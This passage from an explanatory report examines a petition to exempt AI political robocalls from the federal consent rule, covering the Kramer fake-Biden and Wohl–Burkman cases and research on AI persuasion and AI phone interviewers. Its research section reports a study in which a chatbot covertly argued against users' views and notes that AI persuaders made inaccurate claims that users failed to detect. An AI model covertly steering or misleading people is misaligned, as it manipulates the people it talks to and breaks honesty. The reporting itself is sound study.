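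But the consent rule also lets individuals decide whether to receive these calls, and campaigns can still have volunteers call people. Volunteers' time limits how many people a campaign can disturb. A canvasser might visit 100 homes in a day, while software can call 100,000 phones. The National Consumer Law Center's *Amicus Brief* (2020), filed in *Barr*, argued that protecting people and the phone network from a flood of such calls was a compelling interest.

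Courts protect people from unwanted speech most strongly at home and expect them to put up with more of it in public. That distinction is harder to apply to cellphones, because the caller can't know whether someone will answer in bed, at work or on a bus. Easterbrook treated the phone in a person's pocket much like the one at home, because either call takes some of the owner's time and attention. People can also silence a cellphone more easily than they can avoid a loudspeaker outside the window, but they may then miss calls they want.

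### AI-generated political speech

Political speech made with AI still has constitutional protection. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge in California ruled in August 2025 that a state law against deceptive AI-generated election content violated the First Amendment. Christopher Kohls had challenged the law after making a parody campaign video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice.

The decision helps Club for Growth only a little, because California had restricted what people could say about candidates and elections, while the TCPA's restriction depends only on whether the voice is artificial and whether the recipient agreed to the call. Kohls also posted the video online, where people could choose whether to watch it, while the robocalls would go to people who had not agreed to receive them.

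Club for Growth's free speech claim is stronger for recorded AI messages than for conversational AI calls. If a candidate approves a script and software reads it, the words are plainly the campaign's, but when a language model composes each reply, nobody at the campaign has chosen the exact words. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, that a Character.AI chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment. Another court could easily disagree, especially if a campaign had told the model which positions to defend.

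## Deceptive election calls and the penalties for them

Tim Harper warned that granting the request would weaken a deterrent to deceptive calls. His argument depends on a lack of consent being easier to prove than deception. It is easier partly because the caller has to prove that the recipient consented, and because a call can break the rule even if nobody answers it.

The FCC applied these rules in its *Forfeiture Order* (2023) against Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, whose robocalls discouraged people from voting by mail. A year later it fined Steve Kramer for calls that imitated President Biden, but not under the consent rule.

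### The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire

Kramer, a political consultant, spent about two days and $150 creating the calls. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs the process from emails, phone records and an interview with him. On Friday 19 January 2024, he asked a calling company, Voice Broadcasting, for a Sunday-night robocall to about 25,000 numbers. At 8:57 the next morning, he emailed a script to a New Orleans magician he knew, who used software from ElevenLabs to imitate Biden's voice. Kramer had two versions of the recording 76 minutes later.

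The fake Biden told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election" and said that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump. In fact, people who vote in a primary can still vote in November. Kramer wrote "malarkey" into the script because it was Biden's catchphrase.

For the caller ID, Kramer chose the cellphone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state Democratic chair who was helping run a write-in campaign for Biden. He found the number in a public filing. Voice Broadcasting then added a sentence telling people who wanted no more calls to press two or call Sullivan's number.

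The company made 9,581 calls on Sunday evening, two days before the primary, and had finished by 7:12. Strangers started calling Sullivan back that evening, and she reported the calls to the state attorney general's office the next morning.

Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace a spoofed call (one with a false caller ID). Investigators traced these calls by asking each company where it had got them. A phone industry group found that Lingo Telecom had put many of them onto the public network. Lingo said it got them from Life Corporation, which named its sister company Voice Broadcasting. Kramer was Voice Broadcasting's client. On 6 February, two weeks after the primary, the FCC told Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. The magician went public on 23 February, and Kramer admitted his role three days later.

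### What happened to Kramer

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for caller ID spoofing. It had to show that he knowingly caused the calls to display misleading caller ID and that he intended to defraud or harm someone. It checked 3,000 of the calls, set a base fine of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. A spoofing charge suited these calls because it applies equally to landlines and cellphones. When the agency proposed the fine, Gomez (2024) supported it in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, writing that the calls "compromised trust in democracy itself".

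Lingo had given the calls the highest level of caller ID authentication without checking that its customer had any right to use Sullivan's number. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine, and Lingo settled in August 2024, agreeing to pay $1 million and vet its customers more carefully.

A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer in June 2025 of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Kramer admitted arranging the calls and said he had wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it. They also argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden wasn't a declared candidate in the primary. Proving who made the calls was not enough for a conviction, because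 prosecutors also had to prove that the calls fit the state's definitions of the crimes.

The League of Women Voters and three voters who got the call had more success in a civil suit, which has a lower standard of proof. Kramer never appeared, so the court treated their allegations as true. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) calculated $500 for each voter under the TCPA and $2,000 under two state election laws, then tripled the total to $7,500 each because Kramer had acted knowingly. The court entered judgment against him in November 2025 and banned him from similar conduct nationwide.

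Kramer refused to pay the three voters their $22,500 or the FCC its $6 million, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The Congressional Research Service noted, however, that the Justice Department recovered $9.9 million from an Idaho resident in 2024 for thousands of spoofed robocalls.

All three voters got the call on landlines, so Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation argued that the landline exemption protected them. Judge Steven McAuliffe of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire rejected the argument in *Order* (2025). He said that even an exempt political call must have a working automated opt-out, and that giving people Sullivan's private number plainly didn't qualify. The two companies later settled and agreed to adopt a plan to prevent similar calls, according to the League of Women Voters.

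McAuliffe's reasoning matters for the petition because Club for Growth has offered to accept an automated opt-out as a condition for cellphone calls too. If the FCC adopted that condition, someone who copied Kramer's method would fall outside the exemption and still owe damages. The recording would be good evidence that the opt-out was a sham.

### The Wohl and Burkman calls

In 2020, tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas got recorded calls about voting by mail, according to Swenson. The recording warned that police would use mail voters' personal information to track down people with old warrants, and that credit card companies would use it to collect debts. It named Wohl and Burkman, who were behind the calls, and a fictitious organization they ran.

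FCC investigators got call records from two dialing companies, compared the numbers with a database of cellphone numbers, and found 1,141 calls to cellphones. They interviewed two of the recipients, who both said they had never consented. This was enough to establish a lack of consent because Wohl and Burkman offered no evidence that anyone had consented.

The two men argued that political calls were exempt and that the dialing companies, not they, had made the calls. They added that many calls had gone unanswered and that they had identified themselves and given a phone number. The FCC rejected these arguments, noting that Burkman hadn't used the dialing platform's option to remove cellphones from the list.

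The fine was $4,500 a call, for a total of $5,134,500. The FCC could impose it without deciding whether the warning about mail voting was false or whether it frightened anyone. The case is the clearest example of the power to fine callers that opponents of the petition want to keep.

The FCC's fine covered only a small share of Wohl and Burkman's calls. Even if they made just 20,000 in all, the FCC's case included fewer than 6% of them. The consent rule didn't apply when the same recording went to a landline.

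The case was also slow. The FCC learned of the calls in September 2020, proposed the fine in August 2021 and imposed it in June 2023. The Congressional Research Service found that none of that year's robocall penalties, including this one, were collected during the year.

A suit brought under other laws by a Black voting rights group and several voters got results sooner. In October 2020 a federal judge in New York found that the calls would have "a substantial intimidating effect" on reasonable voters and ordered the two men to call the recipients again before the election with a correction. The men later agreed to pay up to $1.25 million to settle the case, which New York's attorney general had joined.

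They also faced criminal charges in Michigan and Ohio, the legal news site Above the Law (2021) reported. In Ohio they pleaded guilty to telecommunications fraud, and their sentence included a large amount of community service, according to the National Law Review's *TCPAWORLD AFTER DARK* (2023).

### What 100,000 calls could cost

A group that plays a misleading recording to 100,000 cellphones without consent could owe $50 million in damages, or $150 million if the violations were willful. If the FCC granted the petition and the group met its conditions, it would owe nothing under the consent rule, no matter how misleading the recording was.

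The amount the group would now pay depends on how many people sue. If 100 recipients each won $500, it would owe $50,000, or 50 cents for each of the 100,000 calls it made. The biggest financial risk is a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone who got the call. Consent cases often suit class actions because the recipients all heard the same recording, although the court may have to determine which of them had agreed to receive it.

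If Kramer had owed $500 in TCPA damages for each of his 9,581 calls, the total would have been about $4.8 million, or $14.4 million if tripled. But only three recipients sued, and the TCPA part of their award was $4,500.

An honest group faces the same damages. If it called 100,000 people it believed had consented, but 2% had not, it could owe $1 million even if its message was accurate.

### The laws that would remain

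Most of the other laws against deceptive calls require someone to prove more than a consent claim does.

| Law | What someone must prove | How quickly it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Truth in Caller ID Act | The caller knowingly caused a misleading caller ID to appear, intending to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully gain something | The FCC proposed Kramer's fine four months after the calls |
| Voting Rights Act, section 11(b) | The caller intimidated, threatened or coerced voters, or tried to | A judge ordered Wohl and Burkman to correct their calls before the election |
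| State laws against voter suppression and impersonating candidates | Each part of the crime, beyond a reasonable doubt | The jury reached its verdict on Kramer 17 months after the calls |
| State political deepfake laws | Usually, that a realistic fake imitated a candidate without a required disclosure | Varies, but a court may be able to order a quick halt |
| State robocall laws | In states like Indiana, that the caller played a recording without consent | A lawsuit can take years, unless a judge orders an early halt |
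| Sponsor identification laws | The message didn't say who was responsible or, in some states, who paid | The recording is immediate proof, but the New Hampshire judgment took 22 months |

The Truth in Caller ID Act doesn't require proof that anyone believed the caller. But it doesn't apply to a group that displays its own number, as an established organization probably would.

Voter intimidation law covers more than threats of violence. Courts have asked whether a reasonable recipient would see the message as threatening some injury, including legal trouble or financial loss, to deter people from voting. McAuliffe thought Kramer's message could qualify because it suggested that people who voted in the primary would lose their vote in November. It didn't matter that the three voters had recognized the fake and voted anyway. However, a recording that makes false claims about a candidate's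 record on taxes wouldn't normally threaten anyone.

Courts also disagree about whether private citizens can sue under section 11(b). A federal court in Washington State decided in 2023 that they could, but one in Alabama decided in 2025 that they couldn't. If the Alabama court is right, voters would have to rely on the US attorney general to sue. Even a court that lets voters sue may not act quickly. The New Hampshire court refused the League's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued, partly because it saw no danger of irreparable harm without one.

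State deepfake laws most directly target calls like Kramer's, but they vary widely, and a federal judge has struck down one of California's. They generally apply to imitations of real people, so they wouldn't cover false statements by an AI interviewer with an invented voice. Insurance Journal reported that President Trump was considering in late 2025 whether to pressure states to stop regulating AI, and that 36 attorneys general urged Congress not to override state laws.

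A state robocall law that requires consent is the closest substitute for the federal rule, because someone suing under it has to prove much the same facts. People in states without such a law would not have that option.

New Hampshire requires a recorded political message to name, within 30 seconds, the candidate or organization behind it and whoever paid for it. Recipients can claim at least $1,000 if a violation injures them. A candidate attacked in the message may have no claim. In 2014 the state's supreme court rejected a suit by a candidate targeted by a misleading robocall because he had not shown that the missing disclosures injured him. A group that makes the required disclosures can also lie in the rest of the message without violating this law.

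### Stopping a call before people vote

Kramer's calls took only about an hour, so no court or agency could have stopped them in time. Public corrections came faster than legal action. Reporters covered the calls the next morning, the White House confirmed that Biden hadn't recorded the message, and Sullivan spent the day before the primary correcting it.

The consent rule wouldn't have stopped those calls any sooner, but it could help against a calling campaign that continues for days. A recorded call to a stranger's cellphone is illegal regardless of its content, so regulators can tell a phone company to stop carrying such calls without first deciding whether their claims are true. If the FCC granted the petition, regulators would need evidence of another violation, such as a false caller ID or a missing opt-out. They might find that within a day, but a dispute over whether the calls were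 misleading could easily last past the election.

### How much the consent rule deters deception

Supporters of the petition can cite Kramer as evidence that callers willing to impersonate a president are less likely than others to obey the consent rule. He falsified his caller ID, risked decades in prison and believed nobody could trace him, so the prospect of owing $500 a call was unlikely to deter him. Club for Growth, by contrast, asked for permission first.

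Wohl and Burkman are a better example for the petition's opponents. They gave their names, so the FCC couldn't have relied on a failure to identify the caller. It relied instead on the lack of consent, which it could prove mostly from phone records. If the petition's exemption had existed in 2020, and the two men had offered an opt-out and kept to the call limit, the FCC would not have had that case. The New York lawsuit and the Ohio prosecution could still have gone ahead, and the New York judge acted long before the FCC did.

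The petition would make the most difference for a group that gives its name, calls from its own phone number, and misleads people without threatening them or imitating anyone. The possible damages for 100,000 such calls would fall from $50 million to zero, and few of the remaining laws would apply. The group can already make the same claims through volunteers, mail or television without risking those damages. The consent rule also applies the same possible damages to truthful recordings, so it deters false recordings only by deterring recordings in general. This is a crude way to discourage lying, but no official has to decide which political claims are true.

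The FCC could keep part of the deterrent by requiring, as conditions of an exemption, accurate caller ID and permission from any real person whose voice the caller clones. A caller who broke either condition would again owe $500 a call, and the person imitated could usually establish whether they had given permission with a short statement. These conditions would address Rouzer's warning about deepfakes of recognizable voices better than the ones Club for Growth proposed. But the statute ties such conditions to privacy, so the FCC would have to explain how a rule about cloned voices protects the privacy of the people called. A condition that political messages be true would be much harder to defend.

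## What experiments show about AI calls to voters

Club for Growth wants to make AI calls because it expects them to work, and many of its opponents fear that they will. Apparently nobody has published a trial in which a conversational AI called American voters uninvited about an election, so predictions about such calls have to combine two kinds of evidence. Researchers have tested recorded political calls in large field experiments, two of which covered about a million voters in total. They have tested AI persuasion mostly in text chats with people who had agreed to take part.

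### Recorded calls and turnout

On average, recorded calls do little to raise turnout. *The Efficacy of Political Advertising* (Kling and Stratmann, 2016) cites two reviews of earlier experiments. Donald Green, Mary McGrath and Peter Aronow estimated an increase of 0.156 percentage points, or one extra vote for every 641 people called. Green and Alan Gerber estimated 0.113 points. Neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. But Green and Gerber's margin of error included effects as large as 0.563 points, or one extra vote for every 178 people called, which would be worthwhile for a campaign paying a few cents a call.

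A test under unusually favorable conditions found no clear effect either. The day before the 2006 Republican primary in Texas, Don Willett's campaign for the state supreme court sent out a recording by Governor Rick Perry, who was very popular with the Republicans it called. Researchers randomly chose which households got the call in some areas and which whole precincts got it in others. Randomizing by precinct let them study vote choice, since individual ballots are secret but precinct totals are public. The call reached 85% of its targets, mostly on answering machines. It did not significantly change turnout or Willett's margin, according to J-PAL's *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?*

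Kling and Stratmann got a more encouraging result in the 2014 midterms. They picked 252,000 landline numbers in six states, belonging to households with 539,567 registered voters, focusing on likely Republicans who voted only sometimes. They randomly assigned each household to get calls on zero, one, three or six days. The recordings lasted 35 to 45 seconds and urged people to vote Republican.

In the control group, 48.9% voted. Calls on three days raised turnout by 0.65 percentage points, while calls on one day or six days made no clear difference. The published version, *Large-Scale Evidence for the Effectiveness of Partisan GOTV Robo Calls* (Kling and Stratmann, 2022), gives the three-day effect as seven extra votes per thousand people called, and the effect across all the groups that got calls as three per thousand.

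The petition's limit of three calls in 30 days happens to match the most effective number in this experiment. If the result held for cellphones, a group that made all three calls to 100,000 similar voters just before the election might gain about 650 votes. The weaker result for six days suggests that extra calls can be counterproductive, so each group might gain less if 25 groups called the same person. That is partly a guess, because all the calls in the experiment came from one campaign. The six-day group also showed a borderline gain of 0.43 points after the researchers adjusted for age, income and other traits.

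The wording may matter as much as the number of calls. Before a 2008 primary, Gerber and colleagues sent a recording that reminded people they had skipped the previous primary and that voting records are public. Turnout rose by about two percentage points among those it reached. A follow-up in that November's general election found only a weak effect. *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, which reanalyzes 240 American experiments on mail, canvassing, calls and texts, reports a similar pattern, with effects on turnout shrinking by 33% to 76% in high-profile elections.

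There is much less evidence on whether recorded calls change whom people vote for. Adam Zelizer, who has run robocall experiments, told Quartz that almost all the research is about turnout.

In an experiment across 18 US counties, David Nickerson found that paid live callers were more likely to raise turnout when they used interactive scripts and spoke at an easy pace. If calls work because they are conversations, an AI agent might do better than a recording.

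### AI persuasion in text chats

By 2025, researchers had found that AI could persuade voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues later compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Their 6,923 participants were paid and had consented to take part, but didn't know whether they were typing to a person or a machine.

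In three of the four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, chatted about it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings about 13 points more than a nonpolitical chat did. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, and professional canvassers moved them 6.9.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from writing speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters they had coached.

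That result matters for phone calls because 294 words take about two minutes to say at 150 words a minute, a fairly normal speaking pace, and many people would interrupt or hang up first. Human callers also talk much faster than debaters type. AI would therefore probably lose much of its lead over humans on the phone. It could still be persuasive, since the slowed-down AI did as well as the best human group.

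When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would matter little to a campaign that called in the last week before an election.

AI also got people to act, at least when little was at stake. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Chatting with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for chatting with a professional canvasser. Earlier work, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), covered petition signing as well as donations. Signing a petition online is much easier than going to vote, so neither result shows that an AI call would raise turnout.

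In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They paid 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use a custom chatbot with voice and text modes. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive chat.

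The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although a more sensitive scale showed a small effect. The single open chat moved support by 21 points. Four in ten people in the quiet group never encountered an argument about basic income, because the topic rarely fitted their conversations.

Each side of the robocall dispute could cite part of this result. An AI campaign call is more like the open chat, since the caller chooses the subject and can raise it immediately. But the chat's participants were completing a paid survey, and the researchers had chosen an issue on which few Americans have firm views. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarized issues and in prominent elections.

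### Whether voters would stay on the line

A phone call can persuade only people who answer and keep listening. *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI interviewer on 104 members of an American survey panel. All had chosen to take surveys by phone, and the panel pays members for completed surveys, but nobody had told them an AI would call.

Over three days, 70 of the 104 picked up. Of those, 29 hung up during the introduction, which told them they were talking to an AI. Another 11 stopped partway through the questions, and 30 finished. The trial had no human interviewers for comparison, so some of the 29 might have hung up on a human too.

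Completion was much lower in Peru, where only 131 of 2,539 direct calls, or 5.2%, led to a completed interview (Lang and Eskenazi, 2025, *Telephone Surveys Meet Conversational AI*). The calls went mostly to university students, who were customers of the company that commissioned the survey. They got a text message the day before, and those who finished could win headphones.

Suppose the same share of people finished an AI campaign call as finished the Peruvian survey, and the call changed their positions as much as Velez and colleagues' open chat did. Of every 1,000 people called, 52 would finish and about 11 would change their position on the issue. A stranger's call about a Senate race would probably have a lower completion rate and persuade fewer of those who finished. Even 11 in 1,000 could matter in a very close race, but that is about 1 percentage point, compared with the 21 points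 that the chat produced among paid participants.

Voters might also react with hostility. The AAPC Foundation, which is linked to the political consultants' trade group, commissioned a national survey that found voters were uncomfortable with the most public-facing uses of AI in campaigns (Greenwood, 2026, *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*). People don't always act on such discomfort, though. Among the panel members who finished Leybzon and colleagues' survey, 86% rated the experience as neutral or positive, but anyone who hated it could have hung up before that question.

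### Recognizing an AI voice

Federal rules don't require callers to say that a voice is synthetic, so voters may have to work it out themselves. In listening tests by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025), people correctly identified AI-generated voices only about 60% of the time. About 80% of the time, they thought a cloned voice and a recording of the real speaker belonged to the same person.

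Those participants only heard recordings. A live call gives other clues that the caller is an AI, such as odd pauses or a strange answer to an unexpected question, but a phone line removes some of the detail in a voice. Marlar and Leon write in *Gallup Launches Research on AI Phone Interviewing* that someone can now complete a phone interview without realizing that the interviewer is an AI, unless the caller says so.

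The three New Hampshire voters who sued over the fake Biden call had recognized it as fake, but they knew Biden's voice and the message made a strange request. A voter who hears an invented voice asking ordinary survey questions has far fewer clues that the voice is AI-generated.

### AI interviewers and the accuracy of polls

Club for Growth's claim about better polls depends partly on who agrees to talk to an AI. Increasing a random sample from 1,000 interviews to 10,000 cuts the margin of error from about 3 points to 1, but it doesn't correct for the people who hang up. Gallup has made more than half a million call attempts in pilot tests on four continents, but Marlar and Leon still list as an open question whether people who complete AI interviews differ from those who don't.

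People are less likely to complete older automated surveys, which play recorded questions, than surveys with human interviewers. *Easy, Informative, and Cheap?* (Avdeenko, Gaertner and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in a survey of 12,017 people in rural Pakistan. The automated calls had a 57% lower pick-up rate and a 91% lower completion rate. *Exploring barriers to IVR surveys and the effectiveness of human follow-up calls* found that in Uganda, 1.9% of people completed an automated survey and 11.8% completed one with a human interviewer.

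Conversational AI should do better than a recorded menu, and it has been improving. In Leybzon and colleagues' first trial, in March 2025, 32% of the people who began the survey finished it. The developers then reduced delays and fixed stuttering and misheard answers, and in April 73% finished. Part of that gain came from giving some people a shorter survey, but completion of the long version also rose, to 57%.

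A pollster also needs the AI to record answers correctly. In the March trial, when a respondent answered "liberal" to a question that offered "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal", the AI sometimes chose "somewhat liberal" without checking, so the developers changed it to ask. *Automated Survey Collection with LLM-based Conversational Agents* reports that in a trial with eight people, the software worked out 98% of answers correctly even though 7.7% of the words in the transcripts were wrong. In Peru, Lang and Eskenazi judged the AI's data nearly as good as human interviewers' on structured questions, but the AI was worse at drawing out detail on open ones.

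An AI interviewer might also change the opinions it is supposed to measure. In an experiment with 2,243 American adults, a chatbot that asked follow-up questions about immigration and tariffs got fuller answers but may have shaped people's views, according to *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions*, from Ohio State's Democracy Institute. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reports that people rated AI interviewers well in both text and voice but answered in different styles, so a pollster couldn't simply merge the two sets of answers.

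None of these trials compared an AI phone poll with an election result, which would be the most direct test of the claim. A pollster could already run that test in the United States with people who consented beforehand.

### Reaching voters in other languages

The evidence from real calls is stronger for the technical part of Club for Growth's language claim. Gallup's pilots used seven languages, and Marlar and Leon say the AI can switch languages during a call. The system in Peru spoke Spanish with a Peruvian accent, and its median conversation lasted more than six minutes.

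Ricardo Ramírez found no clear effect on turnout when he tested recorded calls to Latino voters in an experiment published in 2005. An AI agent that can answer questions in Spanish might do better, particularly with people who don't know how to register or where to vote, but only if it gives them the right answers.

### False and incomplete answers

Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center warned that AI callers could make false promises or leave things out. That concern was well founded for early chatbots. When election officials and other experts tested five models for the AI Democracy Projects in early 2024, they rated about half of the answers inaccurate. Today's models are much stronger, so that figure is a poor guide to how often a 2026 call would mislead someone about a polling place.

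In more recent research on persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues used software to fact-check what the persuaders wrote. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. A campaign's choice of model could therefore greatly affect the accuracy of its calls, and voters would have no way of knowing which model was calling.

Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. AI made about 37 checkable claims per chat, more than anyone could look up while talking. A phone call would probably contain fewer, but the voter would have no text to check afterward.

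NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who already ask chatbots to research their ballots or even help them choose a candidate. These voters choose the chatbot and can compare its answer with another source. In a campaign call, the caller picks the model, writes its instructions and has an interest in the outcome, so even good accuracy scores for public chatbots would not settle Panditharatne's concern.

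### Evidence from calls and evidence by analogy

The table separates what researchers have tested in actual phone calls from what people infer from other settings.

| Prediction | Evidence from phone calls | What the rest depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded political calls raise turnout | Large field experiments, with effects from zero to under one point in most cases | Assuming that cellphone users react like landline users |
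| Recorded calls change whom people vote for | The Texas experiment, with no significant effect | Assuming that other messages and races would give similar results |
| AI agents can speak to people in many languages | Gallup's pilots and the survey in Peru | Assuming that voters would welcome political calls from them |
| AI interviewers make polls more accurate | Trials of completion and answer quality, but no check against an election | Assuming that people who stay on the line resemble those who don't |
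| Conversational AI calls change voters' minds | None | Text chats with paid participants |
| Voters can't tell that a caller is an AI | Gallup's observation that people may not notice | Listening tests with recordings |
| AI callers mislead voters with false answers | None | Fact-checks of text chats and tests of public chatbots |
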